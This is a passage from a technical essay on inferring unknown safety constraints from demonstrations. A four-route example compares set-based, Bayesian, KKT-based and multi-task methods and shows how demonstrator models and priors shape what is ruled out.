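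Other mistakes produce a contradiction. If the driver strays into *a* instead, that trip implies that *a* is open, while the trips through *c* imply that it is closed. No constraint fits both, so the observer knows that some assumption is false. The 2019 method keeps the demonstrations as proof of safety and drops as few as possible of the inferences from trajectories that score better than the demonstrations. Here it would drop the inference that *a* is closed and report *a* as certainly allowed because of one mistake, however many correct trips there were. CoCoRL cannot detect such mistakes this way, since a convex hull always exists. Lindner and colleagues name the assumption that demonstrations are safe as one of its main limitations.

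A wrong cost function usually makes the bounds too strict. If b is open but the driver avoids it because of a toll the observer doesn't know about, the observer will wrongly conclude that b is closed. In the grid method, this mistake can't make a closed cell look permitted, because only a visit can show that a cell is permitted. It can when the hypothesis class links cells. Suppose the observer knows that a and exactly one other cell are closed. The other closed cell is d, but the driver avoids b because of the toll. The observer concludes that b is closed and therefore that d is certainly allowed.

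The hypothesis class can also be too small to contain the truth. If all three cells are closed but the observer considers only constraints with at most two closed cells, then {a, b} is the only one that fits, and d again appears certainly allowed. Chou and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they learned a U-shaped obstacle, which takes three boxes to describe, by adding boxes only when the data required them. After two demonstrations, two boxes still fitted the data, and the method marked some safe ground as certainly forbidden. The third demonstration required a third box, which removed the error but also made the certain regions smaller.

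They prove that the guarantee holds with more boxes than necessary but fails with too few. With too few, the only remaining guarantee is that each box in a consistent solution touches some part of the real obstacle. Data alone can never show that there are enough boxes, because part of the obstacle may lie where no demonstrator had a reason to go. Someone has to set an upper limit from outside knowledge, and a higher limit may shrink the regions that are certainly allowed or certainly forbidden.

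## Whether behaviour never observed is evidence of a constraint

After ten trips through c, the greedy algorithm with a threshold of 0.1 marks d as forbidden, the Bayesian observer with $\beta=1$ puts the chance that d is forbidden at 96%, and the set of constraints that fit an optimal demonstrator leaves d undetermined. All three use the same recordings and the same eight hypotheses. Much of the disagreement comes from their different assumptions about a driver who passes up an option.

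### What an untaken route shows

Suppose the observer is unsure about only one cell. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent would go through that cell on a given trip if it were open. Each trip that goes elsewhere multiplies the odds that the cell is forbidden by

$$\frac{1}{1-q}.$$

If the agent would never have used the cell anyway, $q$ is zero and the cell's absence from the recordings is not evidence of a constraint. A single trip that avoids the cell is enough to establish the constraint if the agent would certainly have used the cell when allowed.

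For a Boltzmann demonstrator who can use only c and one doubtful cell $x$, the factor is $1+e^{\beta(k_c-k_x)}$, where $k$ is the cost of a route. The table gives the factor for each doubtful cell when the other two are closed.

| Doubtful cell | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 | Perfect optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (cost 2) | 2 | 8.4 | 404 | unlimited |
| b (cost 3) | 2 | 3.7 | 21 | unlimited |
| d (cost 5) | 2 | 1.37 | 1.05 | 1 |

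If an agent never takes an option that is better than the ones it chooses, this proves a constraint only if the agent optimises. If the option is worse, its absence is evidence of a constraint only if the agent sometimes chooses worse options. So the more reliably the agent optimises, the more we can learn from its trips about a and b, and the less about d.

Both premises also require the agent to know its options. A driver who has never heard of route a will not take it, however good it is, and no value of $\beta$ describes that driver. *Human irrationality* (2021) studies a similar case in reward learning, where a short-sighted person collects a nearby reward because a better one is further away than they plan. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator concludes that the person likes the nearby reward. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming a Boltzmann demonstrator harmed reward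 inference far more than the irrationality itself did when the observer modelled it correctly. In constraint inference, an observer making the same mistake would conclude that a short cut is prohibited when the agent just doesn't know about it.

### How a posterior turns into a set

The Bayesian and set-based answers are closer than they look. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, assume that the demonstrations are equally likely under every constraint that makes them locally optimal and impossible under any other. The likelihood is then 1 for constraints in the consistent set $\mathcal F$ and 0 outside it, up to a common factor. Putting this into Bayes' rule gives

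$$P(C\mid\mathcal D)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{P(C)}{\sum_{C'\in\mathcal F}P(C')} & \text{if } C\in\mathcal F,\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The posterior is the prior restricted to the consistent set and rescaled. If the prior gives every constraint in the set nonzero probability, a cell is forbidden under all of them exactly when its posterior probability of being forbidden is 1, and allowed under all of them exactly when that probability is 0. In the undetermined region, the probabilities come from the prior alone. For an optimal demonstrator on the four routes, the uniform prior gives {a, b} and {a, b, d} posterior probability 0.5 each, so the probability that d is forbidden stays at 0.50.

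In one of the paper's experiments, a simulated drone carries a load of unknown weight, which the model represents as an unknown limit on the squared size of the control input. The single demonstration never went above 97.85, and the known maximum is 100. The optimality conditions show that the unknown limit was not holding the drone back. The drone had no need for a larger input, so not using one does not count as evidence of a constraint. The limit could lie anywhere between 97.85 and 100, and with the paper's uniform prior, a value halfway between them has a 50% chance of being forbidden.

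Assuming equal likelihoods can discard evidence about whether a route is closed. Suppose that a locally optimal driver picks one open route at random, perfects it and ignores the rest. With a and b closed, the driver settles on c half the time if d is open and always if d is closed. Observing one such driver on c therefore favours the hypothesis that d is closed by two to one, and observing ten independent drivers on c favours it by 1,024 to one. The 0-or-1 likelihood ignores this evidence. That modelling choice is defensible when nobody knows how drivers settle on a particular local optimum.

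The Boltzmann posterior leads to the same formula when $\beta$ is large. Dividing the top and bottom of the Boltzmann probability by the weight of route c gives

$$P(c\mid C)=\frac{1}{\sum_{x\ \text{open under}\ C}e^{\beta(k_c-k_x)}}.$$

The term for c is 1. As $\beta$ grows, the term for any better open route grows without limit and drives the probability to 0, while the terms for worse routes approach 0. If c is the only best open route, the probability approaches 1. The likelihood therefore approaches the 0-or-1 rule, and the posterior approaches the prior restricted to the consistent set. After five trips, the chance that d is forbidden has fallen to 0.51 at $\beta=5$, and it approaches 0.50 as $\beta$ grows.

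Ties are an exception. If d also cost 4, even a very reliable Boltzmann demonstrator would use c and d equally often when both were open. Five trips through c would then multiply the odds that d is forbidden by 32, raising the probability to 0.97. The set-based method would still leave d undetermined, because c is optimal whether or not d is open. The Boltzmann observer assumes that the driver breaks ties at random, which is false if the driver takes c out of habit.

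Even without ties, at any finite $\beta$, enough trips through c will make the observer nearly sure that d is forbidden. Reaching 95% takes 61 trips at $\beta=3$ and 439 at $\beta=5$. This inference is sound if the agent makes mistakes at the assumed rate, because d being forbidden is then the best explanation for why none of its mistakes led through d.

### A careful driver mistaken for a careless one

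Suppose the true constraint is {a, b} and the driver is a perfect optimiser. Route d is open, but the driver always prefers c. An analyst with a uniform prior assumes $\beta=1$ and calculates the chance that d is forbidden.

| Trips through c | Analyst assumes β = 1 | Analyst assumes β = 3 | Analyst assumes an optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.998 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

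More data makes the analyst who assumes $\beta=1$ more confident that d is closed, when it is open. A driver with that $\beta$ would take d on 27% of trips if it were open, so the probability of twenty trips without it would be only 0.2%. The analyst therefore attributes the driver's consistency to a closed road. Checking how well the model fits will not reveal the mistake, because {a, b, d} gives every recorded trip a probability of 1.

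The mistake would show up if the driver also had an inferior option that the analyst knew to be open, such as a route e with a cost of 5 and no doubtful cells. Under the $\beta=1$ model, twenty consecutive trips through c would then have a probability of at most 0.2% whatever the constraint, so the analyst would have reason to doubt the model. Learning how reliable a driver is requires choices between options known to be permitted, because a careful driver and a blocked one look the same when every alternative might be closed.

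Admitting uncertainty about $\beta$ keeps the probability that d is closed from rising towards 1. Suppose the analyst starts by giving equal probability to a careless driver with $\beta=1$ and a perfect optimiser. After many trips through c, three equally likely explanations remain: a perfect optimiser with d open, a perfect optimiser with d closed, and a careless driver with d closed. The probability that d is closed therefore levels off at two thirds.

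Advice about $\beta$ from reward learning does not carry over to d. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that assuming too high a value is harmful, because the learner then reads too much into people's mistakes. It recommends a low value as the cautious choice, and shows that under a uniform prior this does no harm even when the person is perfectly rational. In constraint inference, a low $\beta$ weakens the evidence against a and b but strengthens the evidence against d, because a careless driver would have been more likely to try it.

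The same problem would affect attempts to give each observation its own $\beta$. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes this for learning from people's preferences between the outputs of a language model, to give less weight to judgements that are probably biased. The paper suggests the idea could extend to demonstrations. On the four routes, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0 for a distracted driver's trip would cut its weight against a from 8.4 to 2, as intended, but would also raise its weight against d from 1.37 to 2.

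### One careless trip

The assumption that the driver optimises perfectly is also risky. If the true constraint is still {a, b} but the driver goes through b by mistake on one trip out of twenty, no constraint fits all twenty trips, so the consistent set is empty. If that trip is the only one recorded, the consistent set contains {a} and {a, d}, and the observer wrongly reports that b is certainly allowed.

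The Boltzmann demonstrator doesn't solve this problem. The model allows for poor choices, but it gives any forbidden trajectory a likelihood of zero, as Peng and Billard (2024) point out in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*.

The likelihood has to allow violations to account for the mistake, as BICRL does with its penalty. Suppose instead that the driver takes the best permitted route on 95% of trips and picks one of the four routes at random, closed or not, on the other 5%. The best permitted route then has a probability of 0.9625, and each of the others has a probability of 0.0125. With the eight hypotheses and a uniform prior, if the careless trip comes first, the probability that b is forbidden falls to 0.025. One trip through c brings it back to 0.50, and a second raises it to 0.987. After all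 nineteen, it is almost exactly 1, while the probability that d is forbidden remains 0.50.

This model handles both failures above because it treats mistakes as rare and unrelated to cost. However, a visit no longer proves that a cell is permitted. Strictly, the observer should also consider hypotheses that forbid c, although nineteen trips would make those negligible. No region is certainly allowed or certainly forbidden any more, and the observer is left with only high and low probabilities.

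Methods based on the KKT conditions usually relax only some of their assumptions about the demonstrations. In their 2020 paper on uncertainty, Chou and colleagues turn most of the conditions into penalties, so a demonstration can be slightly suboptimal, but they still require every demonstrated state to be permitted. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025) study the reverse problem of inferring an unknown objective when the constraints are known. They note that the KKT approach relies on demonstrations that obey the constraints and reach their boundaries in the right places, which noisy recordings may not do. Replacing the constraints with approximate penalty functions gave better estimates than traditional relaxations on three simulated systems.

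An empty set at least shows that some assumption is wrong. In another experiment by Chou and colleagues, a robot arm had learned about a shelf from two demonstrations and was moving around it when it hit an unmodelled box. No single box-shaped obstacle could explain the demonstrations, the free space the arm had crossed and the collision. The program switched to two boxes and planned a wider path, and the arm reached the goal. In that case the hypothesis class was too small, but an empty set does not identify which assumption failed. A careless demonstration can also empty the set, and adding obstacles cannot reconcile the data with a forbidden cell that the demonstrator visited.

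### Many tasks under one constraint

An analyst can either improve the model of the demonstrator or collect demonstrations whose interpretation depends less on it. If d is the best open route in some other task, a good driver will use it there, which shows that d is allowed. After twenty trips through c, the analyst who assumed $\beta=1$ was 99.8% sure that d was forbidden, but a single trip through d in another task reduces that probability to zero.

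Kim and colleagues build their method on this idea. They start with a single task and treat constraint inference as a zero-sum game between two players. Write $J(\pi,f)$ for the expected total of a reward or cost $f$ under policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy. The players take turns:

1. The policy player trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible while incurring no more cost than the expert under the current constraint.
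2. The constraint player looks at all the agents trained so far, $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_i$, and chooses the constraint $c$ that penalises them most relative to the expert:

$$\max_{c}\ \sum_{j=1}^{i}\big[J(\pi_j,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\big]-\mathcal R(c).$$

The term $\mathcal R(c)$ keeps the choice from changing sharply between rounds. Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the constraints from these rounds leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and whose true cost exceeds the expert's by at most $\bar\epsilon T$. Here $T$ is the length of the task and $\bar\epsilon$ is the constraint player's average regret, which shrinks towards zero with more rounds. The proof assumes that the true constraint belongs to the class being searched, but it doesn't require the expert to be optimal.

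The guarantee holds even if the learned constraint is far too strict. On the four routes, forbidding d does no harm as long as the agent keeps doing the same task, since the expert never used d. Training methods commonly add some randomness to the agent's choices, so the agent occasionally tries d, and the constraint player in the game gains by penalising it. Kim and colleagues identify this as the reason a single task tends to produce a constraint that forbids everything unseen.

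In the multi-task version, each task has its own known reward, but all tasks share the same dynamics and constraint. The constraint player can use only constraints that every expert satisfies, and it sums the cost differences across tasks. One expert's visit to a cell can therefore rule out a constraint on that cell, even if the other experts never enter it.

For new tasks drawn from the same distribution, the guarantee limits the average extra cost to $\bar\epsilon T+3\epsilon T$ and the average loss of reward to $2\epsilon T$. The number of tasks that suffices grows in proportion to

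$$\log\!\Big(\frac{|\mathcal C|}{\delta}\Big)\Big(\frac{2T}{\epsilon}\Big)^{2},$$

where $|\mathcal C|$ is the number of candidate constraints and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. For a task of 1,000 steps and $\epsilon=0.1$, the squared term alone is 400 million. The theorem shows that the approach works in principle but says almost nothing about what ten tasks can achieve.

Ten tasks were enough to identify the walls correctly in the main experiment. A simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze from either of two starting points to one of ten goals along the right-hand side. It could walk through walls, but was penalised for every step inside one. Kim and colleagues divided the maze into a hundred cells and checked which ones each learned constraint marked as wall. A network trained on one task marked all 36 wall cells, but also 15 open cells, which would have blocked more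 than half of the tasks. The network trained on all ten tasks together classified all hundred cells correctly.

Combining ten networks trained separately on the ten tasks worked no better than using one. Averaging their outputs left 16 open cells wrongly marked as walls, and taking the highest output for each cell left 33. Each network had already marked cells as walls because its own expert never visited them, and averaging preserved most of these errors. The demonstrations have to be pooled before anyone infers walls from unvisited cells.

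On single tasks, the game recovered a speed limit and a position limit for the same kind of robot almost exactly. The learner was given the variables that mattered and the fact that the constraint was linear in them, so it could hardly forbid everything unseen. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the expert's actions, the learned limits were no longer exact, but the resulting policies got more reward than the noisy expert and were just as safe.

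Varying the tasks is only a partial remedy. Each permitted area has to be worth using in at least one task, and someone has to record an expert doing every task. Varied tasks also cannot distinguish an obstacle from the backward reachable tube that Qadri and colleagues describe, because a safe expert avoids both in every task.

### Better trajectories generated by a model

When only one task is available, the observer can still look for options that the expert should have preferred. Zhang and colleagues do this with a method called Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), without running any unsafe behaviour on the real system. The counterfactuals are short simulated trajectories that start from a point on a demonstration and then depart from it. The method generates and uses them as follows:

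1. Train a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the system's next state from its present state and control input.
2. Take 24 consecutive steps of a demonstration, add random noise to the controls, and simulate the result with the network. Do this 64 times for each stretch.
3. Score each simulated trajectory by its reward plus an estimate of what the agent could still earn from its final state. Score the expert's own controls in the same way.
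4. Keep only the trajectories that score higher than the expert's, and train the constraint network to give them positive values on average, which mean "forbidden".
5. Train the same network to satisfy an approximate version of the KKT conditions on the demonstrations.

The estimate of future reward in the third step matters because an agent can gain reward for a few time steps by heading for a dead end.

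Zhang and colleagues prove that a higher score implies a violation if the expert is globally optimal and the predictions and estimates are exact. Suppose a simulated trajectory scored higher and broke no constraint. The agent could follow it for 24 steps and then continue in the best permitted way. The whole trajectory would be permitted and earn more than the expert's, which contradicts the expert's optimality. So at least one of the 24 steps must break the constraint.

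None of these conditions holds exactly in practice, so the researchers compared the selected trajectories with the true constraints on five simulated robot tasks. Between 92% and 100% of the trajectories contained a violation. Between 75% and 100% of the states in them were forbidden, so on the worst task about one in four of the states the method used as examples of forbidden behaviour was actually permitted. On a task that forbids a running robot from going too far backwards, no selected trajectory broke the constraint at its first step but 83% were in violation by the last, so looking only one step ahead would have missed this constraint.

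Peng and Billard are more careful about which states they classify as forbidden. They also generate trajectories with higher rewards, but treat the states in them as unlabelled, because even a trajectory that breaks a rule passes through many permitted states. Only states further than a chosen distance from the demonstrations count as reliably forbidden. A distance of zero makes nearly every unvisited state forbidden, and larger distances give laxer constraints. They admit that the distance is tricky to choose, and say it reflects the user's belief about the size of the forbidden region. They also require a trajectory to beat the demonstration by a margin, which allows for small mistakes by the expert. CF-KKT accepts any positive difference, so it can infer a prohibition where a careless expert simply missed a higher reward.

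Evidence from better trajectories is also not enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues trained the constraint network on each kind of evidence separately and measured the share of recorded steps it permitted. The recordings came from suboptimal policies that sometimes broke the constraint.

| Task | Truly permitted | Better trajectories only | KKT conditions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
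| Ant, joint speed limit | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle limit | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| Cheetah, position limit | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker, speed limit | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

With better trajectories alone, the network was trained only on examples of forbidden behaviour and rejected everything. It still ranked forbidden states above permitted ones fairly well, so the problem was its threshold for separating them. The KKT conditions alone mostly gave constraints that were too lax. Combining the two gave constraints that were closest to the truth on average, but too strict on all five tasks.

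Policies trained with the combined constraint broke the true constraint less often than policies trained with the main earlier method for fixed data. The reduction ranged from 35% on the cheetah to 97% on the ant with a speed limit, where the average fell from 87.5 violating steps per thousand to 2.8. The walker still broke its speed limit on 74 steps per thousand. On three of the five tasks, including both of these, the safer policies earned less reward.

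On the four routes, this approach would label a and b as forbidden and c as permitted. It would discard the trip through d, which has a higher cost than the demonstration, so d would have no label. A neural network would still give d a score, which would depend on how the network generalises from the other three cells.

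## How the prior decides what is ruled out

A Bayesian observer also has to assume something about cells that no demonstration uses, such as d, but states that assumption as a prior. Before the first trip, the uniform prior over the eight constraints gives each doubtful cell a 50% chance of being closed. Few people would assume that half the roads in a district are closed, and an observer who starts from 10% draws different conclusions from the same trips.

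### Eliminating a hypothesis and ruling out an action

Eliminating a hypothesis means no longer considering it, which is different from ruling out an action, where an agent refuses to take it. Eliminating a hypothesis can make more actions available to the agent. If the driver is optimal, only the constraints {a, b} and {a, b, d} fit the trips through c, and eliminating {a, b, d} as well would make d certainly allowed. An agent can also have good reason to rule out an action when the observer has eliminated no hypotheses. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$, all eight constraints remain possible after any number of trips through c, but after ten trips a is almost certainly closed.

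An agent might rule out an action only if every constraint in the consistent set forbids it. It might instead use a single posterior and rule out any action whose probability of being forbidden exceeds a chosen threshold. Or it might require that probability to exceed the threshold under every prior in a stated family, so that the decision does not depend on one choice of prior. The table applies these three standards after five trips through c, with $\beta=1$ and a threshold of 50%.

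| Standard | a | b | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every consistent constraint forbids it | open | open | open |
| Over 50% likely to be forbidden, starting from 50% per cell | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| Over 50% likely to be forbidden, starting from 10% per cell | ruled out | ruled out | open |
| Over 50% likely to be forbidden, from every starting point between 10% and 50% | ruled out | ruled out | open |

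In the last three rows, the cells are independent and all have the same prior probability of being forbidden.

### Starting from 10%

With an independent 10% prior on each doubtful cell, {a, b} starts with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 and {a, b, d} with 0.001. An optimal driver's trips through c eliminate the other six constraints but leave this nine-to-one ratio unchanged, so the chance that d is closed stays at 10% however many trips the driver makes.

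| Trips through c | Optimal driver, 10% prior | β = 1, 10% prior | β = 1, 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 56% |
| 5 | 10% | 34% | 83% |
| 8 | 10% | 58% | 92% |
| 10 | 10% | 72% | 96% |
| 20 | 10% | 98% | 99.8% |

With the 10% prior and $\beta=1$, the probability that d is closed passes one half on the eighth trip. Once a and b are almost certainly closed, each trip multiplies the odds that d is closed by 1.37, so raising them from 1:9 to 1:1 takes seven trips. The observer with the lower prior is therefore about seven trips behind the other. At $\beta=3$, each trip multiplies the odds by only 1.05, and the lag is about 45 trips. If the driver is optimal, the observer with the lower prior never catches up. The prior matters much less for a and b. After five trips at $\beta=1$, the 10% prior already gives a 99.8% probability that a is closed and 97% for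 b.

### No prior is neutral

Scobee and Sastry assume a uniform prior, which Anwar and colleagues adopt from them. This prior favours forbidding about half the cells, though it may look neutral. If every subset of a grid's $N$ cells is equally probable, each cell is forbidden with probability one half, so the expected number of forbidden cells is $N/2$. On a nine-by-nine grid that is about 40 of the 81 cells, and the chance that fewer than a third are forbidden is about one in a thousand.

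Statisticians face the same problem in variable selection, where they decide which of $k$ measured variables belong in a model. Each subset of variables is a possible model, just as each subset of cells is a possible constraint. According to *On the Choice of Model Space Priors and Multiplicity Control* (2025), the "seemingly noninformative" uniform prior can put substantial probability on large models. Berger, García-Donato and Pericchi (2026), in *On Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection*, give the example of searching a million genes for those related to a disease. The uniform prior implies a 95% chance that between 499,000 and 501,000 of the genes are related to it.

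In a study of 4,088 genes, the posterior under a uniform prior stayed largely close to the prior, with most genes near 50%. Under a prior that Harold Jeffreys recommended, the same data put one gene at 97% and 97% of the genes below 0.5%.

Jeffreys's prior gives every possible number of variables, from none to all $k$, the same total probability, and divides it equally among the subsets of that size. As *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem* (2010) points out, each variable still has a 50% chance of inclusion, as under the uniform prior. Unlike under the uniform prior, however, the chance of including one variable depends on which others are included. With 30 candidate variables, adding one to an empty model divides the prior probability by 30, while adding a tenth variable to a model with nine divides it by only 2.1.

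Berger and colleagues object that this prior gives the full model as much probability as the empty one. In a study of infant obesity with 47 candidate variables, it implausibly made the model with all 47 the most probable. In constraint inference, the equivalent of the full model is the constraint that forbids every cell that no demonstration visits, which already has the highest likelihood whatever the prior.

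The table compares an independent 10% prior with some of the priors that Berger and colleagues consider. The last column applies each prior to the three doubtful cells on the four routes and gives the chance that d is closed after an optimal driver has shown that a and b are closed.

| Prior | Expected forbidden cells out of 81 | Chance that d is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Every subset equally probable | 40.5 | 50% |
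| Every size equally probable (Jeffreys) | 40.5 | 75% |
| Size $s$ has probability proportional to $1/(1+s)$ | 15.4 | 69% |
| Unknown closure rate with a Beta(1, 2) prior | 27 | 60% |
| Unknown closure rate, uniform from 0 to slightly over one half | 20.5 | 50% |
| Each cell closed independently with probability 10% | 8.1 | 10% |

A prior that favours small constraints can still make d likely to be closed. The prior proportional to $1/(1+s)$ initially gives each of the three cells a 31% chance of being closed. Finding that a and b are both closed suggests that closures are common, which raises d's chance of being closed to 69%. Berger and colleagues conclude that the right choice of prior depends on how much sparsity one requires, so the user still has to decide how many variables, or forbidden cells, to expect.

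For constraints with a fixed shape, the prior also matters because being uniform over the numbers that describe the shape does not make it uniform over places. Suppose a wall occupies an unknown stretch of a corridor one unit long, and the observer treats its two ends as independent uniform draws. A point at position $x$ is inside the wall with probability $2x(1-x)$, which is 50% in the middle, 18% a tenth of the way along and zero at either end of the corridor. If the observer instead treats the wall's centre and length as uniform, and cuts off whatever sticks out of the corridor, these figures become 50%, 34% and 25%. The priors give different probabilities even though both cover the same possible walls and are uniform over the numbers that describe them.

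A similar issue arises with the minimal constraints of Scobee and Sastry, each of which may forbid a state, an action or a feature. Suppose each possible constraint independently has a 10% chance of applying. A cell with no special features is then ruled out with probability 10%. A cell with three features is ruled out with probability 34%, because forbidding either the cell itself or any one of its features is enough to close it.

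### Penalties as priors

Many methods have no explicit prior and instead subtract a penalty $\alpha$ from the log-likelihood for every forbidden cell. This gives the same ranking of constraints as a posterior with the prior

$$P(C)\propto e^{-\alpha|C|}=\prod_{x\in C}e^{-\alpha}.$$

Each forbidden cell contributes its own factor, so the cells are independent under the prior. Each has prior odds of $e^{-\alpha}$ to 1 of being forbidden, which is a probability of $1/(1+e^{\alpha})$. A penalty of zero gives the uniform prior, a penalty of 0.5 gives each cell a 38% chance of being forbidden, and a penalty of 2.2 gives each a 10% chance. *Model Prior Distribution for Variable Selection in Linear Regression Models* (2015) notes that under a prior of this kind the number of included variables is binomial, and the chance of including any one variable becomes negligible as the penalty grows.

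Berger and colleagues report that Villa and Lee first proposed a penalty of 1.2785, equivalent to a probability of 22% per variable. They found this too permissive and suggested $\log k$ as one alternative. For 81 cells, $\log k$ is 4.4, equivalent to a probability of 1.2% per cell, or about one forbidden cell on the grid.

With $\alpha=2.2$ and $\beta=1$, each trip through c adds 0.313 to the log-likelihood of closing d. The penalised estimate therefore switches d from "open" to "closed" on the eighth trip, while the posterior with a 10% prior only rises from just under 50% to 58%.

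Liu and colleagues recommend penalties and other forms of regularisation when several constraints can explain the same behaviour. A penalty produces a single answer but adds no evidence. With an optimal driver, any positive penalty selects {a, b}, treating d as open. The output is the same whether the penalty is 0.01, which implies a 49.8% chance that d is closed, or 5, which implies a 0.7% chance.

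Two common variants do not correspond to any fixed prior. One is Liu and colleagues' objective, which subtracts the penalty from $\log m(C)$ instead of the log-likelihood. Because $\log m(C)$ does not grow with the number of trips, a penalty of 0.5 still leaves b open after a thousand trips through c.

The stopping rule of Scobee and Sastry acts like a prior that becomes stricter as the number of trips grows. Improving the KL divergence by some amount improves the log-likelihood of $n$ trips by $n$ times that amount, so a threshold of 0.1 is equivalent to a penalty of $0.1n$ per constraint. This corresponds to a prior probability of 27% per constraint after ten trips and 0.005% after a hundred. A true prior could not change in this way, because the observer sets it before seeing any trips.

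### Hypotheses with zero probability

Restricting the hypothesis class is equivalent to giving every constraint outside it a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the posterior of each excluded constraint is also zero, whatever the demonstrations show. Suppose an observer with $\beta=1$ considers only a and b as candidates and assumes that d is open. No number of trips through c can change that assumption. If the observer had started with even a one-in-a-million probability that d is closed, 45 trips would have been enough to raise that probability above 50%.

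Zeros in the prior can also make an observer confident of something false. Suppose a and b are both closed, but the observer allows at most one closed cell. After ten trips through c at $\beta=1$, the posterior for {a} is above 99.9%, because {a} explains the trips far better than {b}, {d} or no closed cells. The observer is then almost certain that b is open. A high posterior probability shows only that a constraint explains the data much better than the others in the class. The poor fit can alert the observer to the problem here, since a driver facing only a closed a would go through c on just 24% of trips, and this driver did so on all ten.

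Zero prior probabilities are hard to avoid in practice. Earlier researchers built a library of plausible constraints, of the kind Scobee and Sastry suggest, by calculating which sets of states were likely to be unsafe. Such a library is useful because it leaves out most possibilities, but its builders have to choose correctly which ones to leave out. Where computation allows, giving unusual constraints a small prior probability is safer than giving them zero, since later demonstrations can increase it.

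### What the demonstrations can never revise

The case of the optimal driver is an example of what economists call a set-identified, or partially identified, model, in which even unlimited data would leave several values of an unknown quantity equally compatible with the evidence. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, showed that Bayesian analysis still works in such models if the prior is a proper probability distribution, but warned that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because there are always some quantities for which the posterior is identical to the prior.

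To see where the prior survives, group together the constraints that predict exactly the same behaviour, and write $k(C)$ for the group containing $C$. Then

$$P(C\mid\mathcal D)=P\big(C\mid k(C)\big)\;P\big(k(C)\mid\mathcal D\big).$$

The demonstrations can change only the second factor, the probability of the group. The first factor, the share of that probability that belongs to $C$, stays fixed because every member of a group gives any possible set of demonstrations the same probability. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (Giacomini and Kitagawa, 2020) calls the prior over groups revisable and the prior within each group unrevisable.

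With an optimal driver, the eight constraints on the four routes fall into three groups, according to whether the driver takes a, b or c. A single trip through c shows which group contains the true constraint. That group is the consistent set, and the trip doesn't change the relative probabilities of its two members.

The probability that d is closed may still change, because the choice of group can give information about d. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a flood has closed all three doubtful cells, and that otherwise each is closed independently with probability 10%. Before any trips, d is closed with probability 14.5%. The first trip through c shows that a and b are both closed. This makes a flood much more likely and raises the probability that d is closed to 86%, where it stays however many trips follow.

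Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, conclude from Poirier's work that the posterior on a question can differ from the prior even when the data cannot settle it. The change may come entirely from how the prior links that question to others, so they suggest varying the prior and checking how much the posterior moves. In the flood example, an observer who thought floods impossible would get 10% for d from the same trips.

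### The range over a family of priors

Robust Bayesian inference applies Bayes' rule to every prior in a family and reports the range of posteriors. In the final version of their paper, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021) design a family for set-identified models. It contains a single prior over the groups, which the data can revise, combined with every possible way of dividing the probability within each group. The lowest and highest probabilities that a cell $x$ is forbidden are then

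$$\underline P=P(\text{groups in which every member forbids }x\mid\mathcal D),$$

$$\overline P=P(\text{groups in which some member forbids }x\mid\mathcal D).$$

To minimise the probability that $x$ is forbidden, the observer gives all of a group's probability to a member that permits $x$, if there is one. The lower figure is therefore the total probability of the groups in which every member forbids $x$. To maximise it, the observer favours members that forbid $x$, so the upper figure is the total probability of the groups with at least one such member.

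The driver described earlier picks a route at random, open or not, on 5% of trips and otherwise takes the best open one. This driver makes one trip through b and one through c. If the eight constraints were equally probable beforehand, b and c now each have a 49.4% chance of being the best open route, and a has a 1.3% chance. These probabilities give the following ranges.

| Cell | Lowest chance of being closed | Highest chance of being closed |
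|---|---|---|
| a | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| b | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| d | 0% | 100% |

A single posterior would give about 50% for both b and d. The range shows that the 50% for d comes entirely from the prior, while the 50% for b reflects evenly balanced evidence. A few more trips would settle the question for b.

If the family contains every possible prior, the ranges reproduce the certainly allowed, certainly forbidden and undetermined regions. Take a cell that is undetermined, so the consistent set contains a constraint $C_1$ that forbids it and a constraint $C_0$ that permits it. Let $L_1$ and $L_0$ be the likelihoods of the two constraints, both greater than zero, and consider a prior that gives probability $w$ to $C_1$ and $1-w$ to $C_0$. The posterior probability that the cell is forbidden is

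$$\frac{wL_1}{wL_1+(1-w)L_0}.$$

This fraction goes from 0 to 1 as $w$ does, so the range for the cell is 0 to 1. Where all the consistent constraints agree about a cell, the posterior is 1 or 0 under any prior that gives the consistent set nonzero probability. A worst-case bound therefore gives what an observer can conclude from a Bayesian analysis without specifying the prior.

The argument holds even when $L_1$ and $L_0$ are far apart. After a hundred trips through c at $\beta=1$, the evidence that a is closed is about $10^{92}$ to one, even if b and d are closed as well. But an extreme enough prior can cancel any finite ratio, so the posterior probability that a is closed still ranges from 0 to 1 over all priors. With this family of priors, the observer can therefore learn nothing about a, b or d under the Boltzmann model.

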